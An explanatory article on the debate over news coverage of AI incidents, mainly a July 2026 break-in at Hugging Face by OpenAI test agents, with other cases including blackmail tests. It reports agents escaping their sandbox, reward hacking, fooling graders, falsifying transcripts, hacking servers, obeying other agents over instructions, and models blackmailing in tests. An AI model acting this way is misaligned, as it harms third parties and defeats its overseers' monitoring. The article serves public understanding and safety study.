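# Are AI Incidents Marketing Hype? The Debate over News Coverage of AI Autonomy

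## What the dispute is about

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, comes close to causing it, or goes beyond what its operators allowed. News reports of these events often say that the system "went rogue" or "escaped". Critics object that such stories exaggerate what the systems are, excuse the people who built them and advertise the product. Defenders of the coverage answer that the events are real and that the public needs to know about them. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

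### One event, two headlines

The day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Fortune ran Nolan's *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two days later, TIME ran Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). The Fortune headline presents the models as the actors and mentions OpenAI only as their owner, so a reader may well conclude that the cause lay in the models, and perhaps that they rebelled. In the TIME headline, OpenAI is the one that acted or failed to act, and a reader would naturally wonder what the company neglected. Media researchers use the term "framing" for this choice of which facts, causes and actors come first.

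Other outlets went further in each direction. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) was subtitled "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". The security writer Bruce Schneier named the company as the attacker in *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026). That wording is also slanted, because "cyberattack" suggests that somebody at OpenAI meant to attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The programmer Simon Willison avoided suggesting intent by adding the word "accidental" to his title, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

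A headline can also leave out context that the article provides. The headline on Nolan's article used the words "went rogue" but omitted two points that Nolan explained in the text: OpenAI had removed or reduced the models' safety limits on purpose, and the models were not pursuing a goal of their own choosing.

The effect of grammar on readers is less certain than critics tend to assume. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a fictional medical chatbot whose advice put people in hospital. One version made the chatbot the subject of the sentences, and the other presented it as the company's tool. On a scale of 1 to 100, students assigned the AI almost the same responsibility on average in both versions (49.9 and 49.1). Differences appeared only in a statistical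 model that accounted for the students' experience with AI. Those with little experience blamed the AI more when it was the subject, and the company received less blame in that version. But the raw average for the company was slightly higher in that version, and the effects were barely statistically significant. The results are suggestive, but they are weak evidence that headlines shift blame.

### How an agent takes a step that nobody ordered

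A language model is a program that produces text, one fragment at a time, in response to the text it receives. The computer scientist Cal Newport points out that a model cannot break into anything by itself. It becomes part of an agent when developers connect it to a control program, or harness, that gives it tools such as a browser or a command line. The harness sends the model a task, carries out the actions described in the model's output, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. This loop can run for days without anyone approving each step.

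Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. How isolated a sandbox is depends on its software settings. OpenAI's sandbox was connected to an internal service for downloading software packages. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that this connection alone meant the environment was not truly sealed.

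Safeguards are the other line of defence: training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, filters that catch what the training misses, and monitoring of what the system does. OpenAI had deliberately weakened them for this test. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters that its public products use. It did so because the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack, and a model that refuses to hack gets a low score whatever its ability.

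OpenAI and most outside experts attribute the agents' decision to go after another company to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the people who set the task did not intend. Reward hacking does not require a sophisticated system. OpenAI gives the example of a game-playing program from about a decade ago that was supposed to win a boat race. The program got points for hitting targets along the course, and it circled to hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing. Nobody told it to circle, but circling scored better under a rule that was meant to stand in for winning the race.

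The July test had the same structure with far more capable software. It consisted of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible, and some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort. One was to look for the answers elsewhere, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among the 198 unsolved ones. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing had become more common during an earlier training run, and that the training had then reinforced it.

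People set the task, and the agents took steps towards it that no person had chosen. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to break into another company's servers.

### Five questions

Much of the quarrel comes from people answering one of these questions and treating the rest as settled:

- Did the event happen?
- How much did the system do without direction?
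- Does that show that it had goals of its own?
- Who is responsible?
- Who gains from the telling?

The easiest claim to check is that the break-in happened. According to The Record, Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. OpenAI came forward five days later.

Autonomy is the degree to which the system acted without direction, and it doesn't imply that the system has wishes or awareness. As Dubach points out, the models took many actions without a person approving each one, but people had selected the goal, the test design, the tools, the computing power and the permissions. The evidence for how autonomously the system acted comes from activity logs and the original instructions.

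Experts disagree about the separate question of agency, the capacity to act on goals of one's own. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan that the model pursued the goal it had and "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". Newport calls it nonsensical to think that a language model might develop malicious intent. Both were commenting before OpenAI published its fuller account in late August. In it, the company wrote that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the other agents. This doesn't prove that the agents had desires, but it does make "the system just did its assignment" too simple an explanation.

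Part of the disagreement is about the word "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said the agent had "not gone rogue", because it did what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said in the same article that it "was definitely rogue", meaning that its behaviour was clearly unintended. Neither claimed that the model had turned malicious.

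How autonomous a system is does not settle who is responsible for what it does, because even a highly autonomous system runs where somebody put it. Newport, who sees no rogue agent, blames OpenAI's "sloppiness", and Aanjhan Ranganathan, a computer scientist quoted in Northeastern University's *AI has been stepping out of bounds. Should you be worried?*, says that somebody failed to configure the sandbox properly. Critics worry that the public will blame the machine instead, and there is some evidence that people are willing to. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in invented cases of AI-related harm, such as a scam with a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself, which cannot legally bear any. When the researchers then told them to divide the fault among the people and companies involved,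 the jurors often shifted the AI's share to the victim or the user. Depending on the method of counting, this happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI.

Other experiments are more reassuring for people who want companies held to account. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held developers causally responsible even when they thought the AI had played a leading role in the harm.

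The question of who benefits from publicizing an incident has the least bearing on the other questions. A company can profit from a true story and be hurt by an invented one, so a motive to exaggerate is a reason to check the details more closely, but it is weak evidence about whether the incident happened.

Both sides merge separate questions. Newport argues that there was no rogue agent, which is a claim about agency, and then tells readers outside cybersecurity that there is "not much to personally worry about". But an agent without malice had just broken into a company, and the danger to the next company does not depend on the software's motives, if it had any. The subtitle in The Week makes the opposite mistake by treating a system that acted without direction as one with a mind.

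### Three versions of the hype claim

People who dismiss an incident as hype may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The boldest version of the claim is that the company staged the incident. An anonymous commenter in a Linux users' forum thread, *So an AI agent went rogue. Really?*, wrote that the hack "smells like a marketing stunt at best". In the July case, the victim would have had to cooperate, which is hard to believe given the order of events. Alderson, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, considered and rejected the idea because Hugging Face published first and did not name OpenAI. Hugging Face also said that openly downloadable models had been essential to understanding the attack, which would be an odd thing to say in a campaign for OpenAI. Evidence on staging has to come from logs, police reports and investigators who do not answer to the company. A polished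 press release is not evidence of staging, because a company would want to look good after a real breach too.

A more careful version of the criticism accepts that the event happened but objects to how OpenAI described it. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called the company's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, said OpenAI got to show off a frightening capability while presenting itself as responsible. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, thought talk of a model "going rogue" shifted the blame from the experimenters to the experiment. He added that journalists on deadline tend to repeat such framing. Critics can repeat it too. The scholar Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and passes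 them on as warnings.

One can test this version by comparing the company's first announcement with what came out later, to see whether the omissions flattered it. One can also check whether the company gained or lost customers and money, and whether it ran into political trouble. Alderson doubts that OpenAI had anything to gain from front-page stories about dangerous AI escaping a lab. Even Klingebiel thinks that years of boasting about dangerous products have fed a public backlash against AI. But losses would not rule out an attempt to flatter the company, because such an attempt can fail.

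The third version is about wording and does not depend on motive. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, complains that models are now said to "escape" like prisoners and "hallucinate" where other products would malfunction, and that this suits their makers because it obscures human responsibility. He quotes Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, who says that anthropomorphic language, which gives machines human traits, makes the already hard problem of control harder. The AP Stylebook, the Associated Press's guide for journalists, also advises against attributing human characteristics to AI systems. Proving that an incident was real, or that it hurt the company, would not answer this objection. The relevant evidence is how often news articles use such wording and what readers believe after reading it.

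Defenders of the coverage often refute the claim of staging, which is the weakest of the three, and leave it there.

### The claim on the other side

The opposing view is that playing incidents down leaves the public uninformed about something that affects it. The technology newsletter Platformer made this case under the heading "AI denialism", citing a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Reuters attributed this to people familiar with the matter and could not establish whether it was connected to the Hugging Face break-in.

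The limits of disclosure law give this view some support. Booth reported that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the July incident. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that put more than 50 people at risk of death or serious injury, or threaten property losses above $1 billion. The public learns of less severe incidents only if companies choose to disclose them, victims notice them or reporters uncover them.

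Reassurance can also be wrong. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* sensibly explained that "rogue" agents are not conscious. It then told readers not to worry because such incidents usually happen inside controlled sandboxes, even though it had already described an agent leaving its sandbox to hack a company.

Few of the critics want the press to ignore these incidents. Hutchins thinks the real story, which the press missed, is that OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards in a poorly isolated environment and did not watch them closely enough. He is in effect asking for more coverage, focused on OpenAI's conduct. Anyone who claims that playing incidents down does harm therefore needs evidence about what people know, what they learned only because of the alarming reports, and whether anyone with the power to act did so because of those reports.

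## The Hugging Face incident: first reports compared with the later record

Details of the break-in became public over six weeks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had carried out the attack, and on 5 August its staff described the events at Black Hat, a computer security conference. Two long reports followed on 26 August, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, worked on the case with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

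The first news stories got the basic event right, but they gave little idea of how many agents were involved and could report only part of what OpenAI had done to make the break-in possible.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The events began two months earlier with a training task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent received a spreadsheet task that relied on files on Google Drive, although its sandbox had no internet connection. The agent kept trying and attacked Artifactory, the internal service for software packages. The attack failed, but the agent happened to write a file there. On 12 May another agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using a login that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages. By 26 May agents had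 also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service.

In late June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. OpenAI blocked the routes it had identified and rebuilt the service, and the rebuild also deleted the messages. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

The test behind the incident is called ExploitGym. Each task names a software weakness that the agent has to use to break in and fetch a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got inside. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each to work alone. By 8 July some had found another way to leave messages in Artifactory. METR traced the main message board to an agent that had concluded that its assigned weakness could not produce the flag. That agent posted a request for ideas, and within six hours 76 agents had posted almost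 2,000 messages.

On 9 July agents took over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to reach the wider internet. The next day an agent found working login tokens for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face that made a server return private files, including credentials for the company's internal systems. By that afternoon another agent was running its own commands on a Hugging Face server. According to OpenAI, agents eventually ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to one of the company's computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories.

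At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, suddenly stopped. METR does not know why but suspects that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### How the news came out

Hugging Face's notice of 16 July described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company wrote of "the attacker's agents" but did not know which model was behind the intrusion. It thought the model could have been either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. Most readers would have pictured a criminal using an AI system to attack the company. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

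A day later, OpenAI said that the suspected criminal attack had come from its own models during a test that got out of control. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI said it had reduced the models' refusals for the test, and that they had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online and gone to Hugging Face for test solutions. It called the models "hyperfocused on finding a solution". The statement does not contain the words "went rogue", but *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, attributed that description to the company.

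On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on. Four days later OpenAI added that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The original phrase, "pre-release model", had sounded like advance notice of a product, which is relevant to claims that the episode was advertising. On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that the attack had lasted from 9 to 13 July and that Hugging Face had counted 17,600 actions, most of which had failed.

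The Black Hat talk gave a chronology from inside OpenAI, which Willison (2026) reconstructed from the video in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The talk covered the message boards that agents had been using since May, which the July statement had left out. It also described how agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

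### How many agents took part

Axios' headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), mentions one model, as does Fatimah's. OpenAI named two in its statement. These are counts of models, not agents, and a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, each as a separate agent. But someone who reads that "one of its models" caused a breach will probably imagine one intruder.

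METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had named the right models in July. Hugging Face's first notice, which described thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", came closer to the numbers than the headlines did.

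METR reached the figure of 700 by using an AI model to sort the agents' transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each one wrote and did. It counted any agent whose activity clearly served the attack, which could mean searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face logins, so the figure may include agents that joined only briefly. Still, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

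The size of the group mattered because the agents built on each other's work. The agent that found the login tokens also worked out how to extract files from Hugging Face. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board, and hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing to use it. A single agent might have found one of these openings, but having hundreds try variations at once helps explain how, according to OpenAI, they got from one server to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

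### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI said in July that the models were trying to get the test's answers. METR found that this was only part of the explanation. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out from published material how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the right answer to any task without breaking into anything.

The agents could have submitted it, but the research paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a second check, in which a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the assigned weakness. They spent days trying to fool this grader, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Some tried to replace the target software with a version that was easier to break into, while others tried to falsify their transcripts or interfere with the scoring program. OpenAI said the agents "did all of this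 for no improvement on evaluation score".

The agents were interested in Hugging Face mainly because records of earlier test runs stored there might show how the grader worked. METR had an AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour and tag the reasons they gave, allowing several per agent.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
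| --- | --- |
| Access to the scoring program or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When asked for one main reason per agent, the model chose the scoring program for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier runs for about 30. METR had no time to inspect these classifications closely, and it notes that the two motives are often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want an old test run for either purpose. The July explanation was therefore incomplete but not false. OpenAI kept to it in August, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

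Words such as "wanted" and "expected" are based here on the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts. This text is good evidence of how an agent got from its task to its next step, but it doesn't settle whether the models have agency.

### Who noticed the attack first

The later chronology shows that Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents, but a reader of OpenAI's 21 July statement could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught them itself. OpenAI wrote, "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally," though the same statement credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems.

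Hugging Face's automated monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents on 13 July. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, according to OpenAI's technical report (Willison lists 16 July), as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alarm at OpenAI flagged unusual activity inside its own network. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. When they contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. The two companies did not realise until then that they might be investigating the same incident.

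OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier, though. In late May an internal team observed an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the crash on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The company nevertheless resumed testing three days after the crash.

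OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance at the time. Some of their staff did know about it, so the information evidently didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. That is a more ordinary failure than an AI outwitting its developers. Journalists could hardly have reported it in July, because OpenAI's statement didn't mention it.

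### Whether a person ordered it

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR confirmed that their instructions limited them to one named weakness in one target and warned that any other approach would fail. In a sample of transcripts that METR checked, agents often acknowledged in writing that they were going beyond the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test.

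Agents did take orders from one another. A single coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients divided up many of them and passed them on. OpenAI describes an agent that held back because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate with other agents in certain settings, and a researcher suggested to METR that this training might explain why the agents complied. METR did not investigate the suggestion, which was outside the agreed scope.

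Some agents refused. One called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and added "We won't", according to OpenAI. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did, and the agent that vetoed the email had itself supplied the stolen logins and the first way into Hugging Face. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

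### What OpenAI had done

The August reports showed that the agents were more numerous and better organised than the July coverage suggested, and that OpenAI had been more careless. In July the company called its test environment "highly isolated" and disclosed the reduced safeguards, but it did not disclose that agents had already defeated the environment twice, in May and June, or that its staff had seen signs of this.

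OpenAI had also not explained how little it was monitoring the tests. It has software that reads models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but it did not run that software on these evaluations. Ordinary network security tools were running and raised the alarms of June and July, but those tools look for suspicious network activity, and nobody was reading what the agents openly wrote about their actions.

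OpenAI says that its present monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it expanded that system after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The company also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and control software of its public products. If that holds up, customers have less reason to fear the same behaviour from those products, and the behaviour depended heavily on conditions that OpenAI had chosen.

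One of those conditions was the difficulty of the tasks. The AI critic Eryk Salvaggio has pointed out that 198 tasks went unsolved and that unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Both figures match OpenAI's reports. Unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the test, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board, which is strong evidence that agents went there because they were stuck.

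The 93% refers to tasks, so it does not mean that 93% of the attackers were stuck. A task that the models never solved is also not necessarily impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the assigned weakness, which is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's scoring accepted a correct flag however an agent obtained it, so some impossible tasks may have counted as solved.

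OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and found that agents were more likely to end up on the message board the longer they worked. It now plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping.

### "Civilizations" and "not really hacking"

Some later commentary has described the agents as forming "civilizations", which is understandable given what METR found. The agents took names, appointed "owners" for shared projects and used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. One set up a personal mailbox to manage the large number of messages, and others copied the idea. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began signing important messages cryptographically. METR counted 19 agents that published keys for this purpose and 429 signed messages.

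Knowledge also outlasted the agents that produced it. The board's founder compiled its findings for a successor with a larger computing budget, and a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signatures. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that others could learn from the results. One agent got approval for such an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath".

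The comparison is weak in several ways. The activity that METR studied lasted about four days. Nearly all the participants were copies of one model working on similar tasks, which may be why they understood each other's cryptic messages so quickly. They were all trying to pass a test, and METR saw no sign that they found the general-purpose cheat they were looking for. Their organisation was also uneven. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Several made confident but wrong predictions about when their virtual machines would next reset.

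METR's evidence shows a large, improvised division of labour among agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. This falls well short of a civilization, which is a lasting society with purposes of its own. METR also warns that the AI model it used for its analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

The journalist Eoin Higgins errs in the opposite direction when he claims that this was not really hacking. Some facts support his claim. The agents did not need to break into the first message board, because they used a login that OpenAI had supplied. The Hugging Face tokens were in a public dataset, and nobody at OpenAI intended an attack.

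But the agents did much more than use what they found lying around. They exploited previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, took its credentials, and copied private code and data. METR found that one of them disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine "CI diagnostics". Breaking into someone else's computers is hacking in the ordinary sense of the word. Whether anyone committed a crime is a separate question, which may depend on what people intended. Higgins is right if he means that there was no human hacker, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials.

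### How reliable the record is

OpenAI's report is its own account of its failure, and the outside investigators could check only part of it. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how good the safeguards were or how well OpenAI had responded. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it.

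OpenAI is therefore the main source for the missed warnings, the missing monitors and the figures on unsolved tasks. Its admissions about the warnings and monitors are easier to believe because they embarrass the company. There is less reason to trust its claim that the current monitors would have caught the attack.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. METR says that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

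METR's evidence improved as the investigation went on. At first it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR then sampled 100 messages at random and linked 99 of them to an agent in the larger collection. The delay mattered because METR learned only during the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts.

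They had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless METR was reading a different set of logs. The two reports also disagree on a smaller point. METR mentions two working Hugging Face tokens that the agent found on 10 July, and OpenAI mentions fourteen.

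Another weakness is that METR relied on AI for most of the reading, because many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Its summary of the disguised change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was malicious. METR found no deliberate deception by the model but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

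These problems most affect the detailed claims, such as the breakdown of motives or the exact number of attackers. The broad outline is better supported because it also rests on the messages themselves and on Hugging Face's logs. METR could not test the detailed claims by running the research prototype again under the same conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

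## Other reported cases: tests, misreadings and real breaches

The news stories about Hugging Face described a real break-in. Journalists had told similar stories before about events that turned out to be much milder or never happened, so readers have some reason to doubt each new report. Six other well-known cases, from 2017 to 2026, differ considerably in how far the facts justified the alarm.

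### Facebook's bargaining chatbots

In June 2017 Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about chatbots that bargain. Two bots had to divide a small pile of books, hats and balls, and each was given only its own values for the items. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against each other, scoring points for the value of the items they obtained.

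The scoring did not reward proper English. When the researchers let both bots keep learning through practice, their messages drifted into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they stopped one bot from learning, which kept the other's messages understandable.

About six weeks later, newspapers and websites around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an experiment because its robots had invented a language only they could understand. Some reports said the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that researchers routinely change the settings of experiments.

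The drift in language was real, but the paper treated it as a technical nuisance. Reporters could have read that before writing about a panic. The paper also reported that the bots had learned to feign interest in items they did not value so that they could concede them later. Nobody had programmed this tactic. The stories about a secret language mostly left it out, although it is closer to what people now worry about in AI agents.

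### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary quoted him describing a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could call off its strikes. By this account, the drone "killed the operator" because the operator kept it from earning points. When the trainers penalised it for doing so, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages.

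The story spread in early June, often under headlines about a rogue drone. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

Reporters had a better excuse here than in 2017, because a named officer in the relevant job appeared to have described the event and the conference's host had published his words. But they had no document, no date for the simulation and no second witness, and the story did not hold up once somebody asked the Air Force. Hamilton's scenario illustrates reward hacking well, but it is not evidence that any drone has behaved that way.

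### Blackmail in a fictional office

The blackmail reports of 2025 were about messages that a model really wrote, but in a scenario its developer had made up. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document describing the model's testing. In one test the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails suggesting that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

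The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but having the same values as the model. Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. According to the system card, the model strongly preferred milder means, such as pleading with managers by email, when it had more options.

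TechCrunch's headline described the model as turning to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline. The article explained that the scenario was fictional, but someone who saw only the headline could easily believe the model had threatened real engineers.

A month later Lynch, Wright and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), put 16 models from several companies through similar scenarios. In the main blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The problem was evidently not limited to Anthropic's models. No model resorted to blackmail in a control version where it faced no replacement and had no goal that conflicted with the company's.

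The percentages come from one scenario that the researchers designed to make blackmail likely. They don't measure how often an AI assistant in a real office would do the same, and Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such case in actual use.

Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it treated the situation as real in its reasoning, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it treated it as a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, tests may underestimate the danger. But the researchers did not assign the two beliefs at random, so some other difference between the runs may explain part of the gap.

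### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), many of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), unflatteringly compared research on AI scheming to the ape-language research of the 1970s, when several psychologists believed they had taught apes to use language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, admirers thought she had invented a compound word, but she might simply have been naming the water and the bird. Herbert Terrace, who led a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, later studied the video recordings and found that Nim was largely copying his trainers' recent signs.

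Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on AI "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They argue that the field relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and has no strong theory of what would count as scheming. They also object to describing model output in terms of wants and intentions. They do not deny that scheming could become a serious risk, but argue that such a risk calls for better evidence.

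The June study addresses part of this criticism. It repeated the tests many times on many models, and its control condition indicates that the threat and the conflict of goals led to the behavior. But the control cannot rule out a simpler explanation. A model that has learned from a great deal of fiction may just be continuing the story when it is given a scenario with a secret affair and a deadline.

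Defenders of such tests can reply that an agent with a real email account would send a real threat, whatever led it to write one. This is a good answer for someone deciding whether to give the agent an account, but it doesn't support the claim that the model wanted to survive. Researchers can also point out that they are looking for failures, as engineers do in crash tests, and that a single failure proves that one is possible.

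Some later work comes closer to what the critics asked for. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how often models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule, before and after training meant to reduce them. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested, so part of the drop may come from the model recognising a test.

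### Posts on Moltbook

Readers of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, often could not tell whether an AI had written a post. Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, opened the site in late January 2026 and let people watch. Within days, accounts registered to agents had founded a mock religion, discussed private languages and posted manifestos against humanity. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

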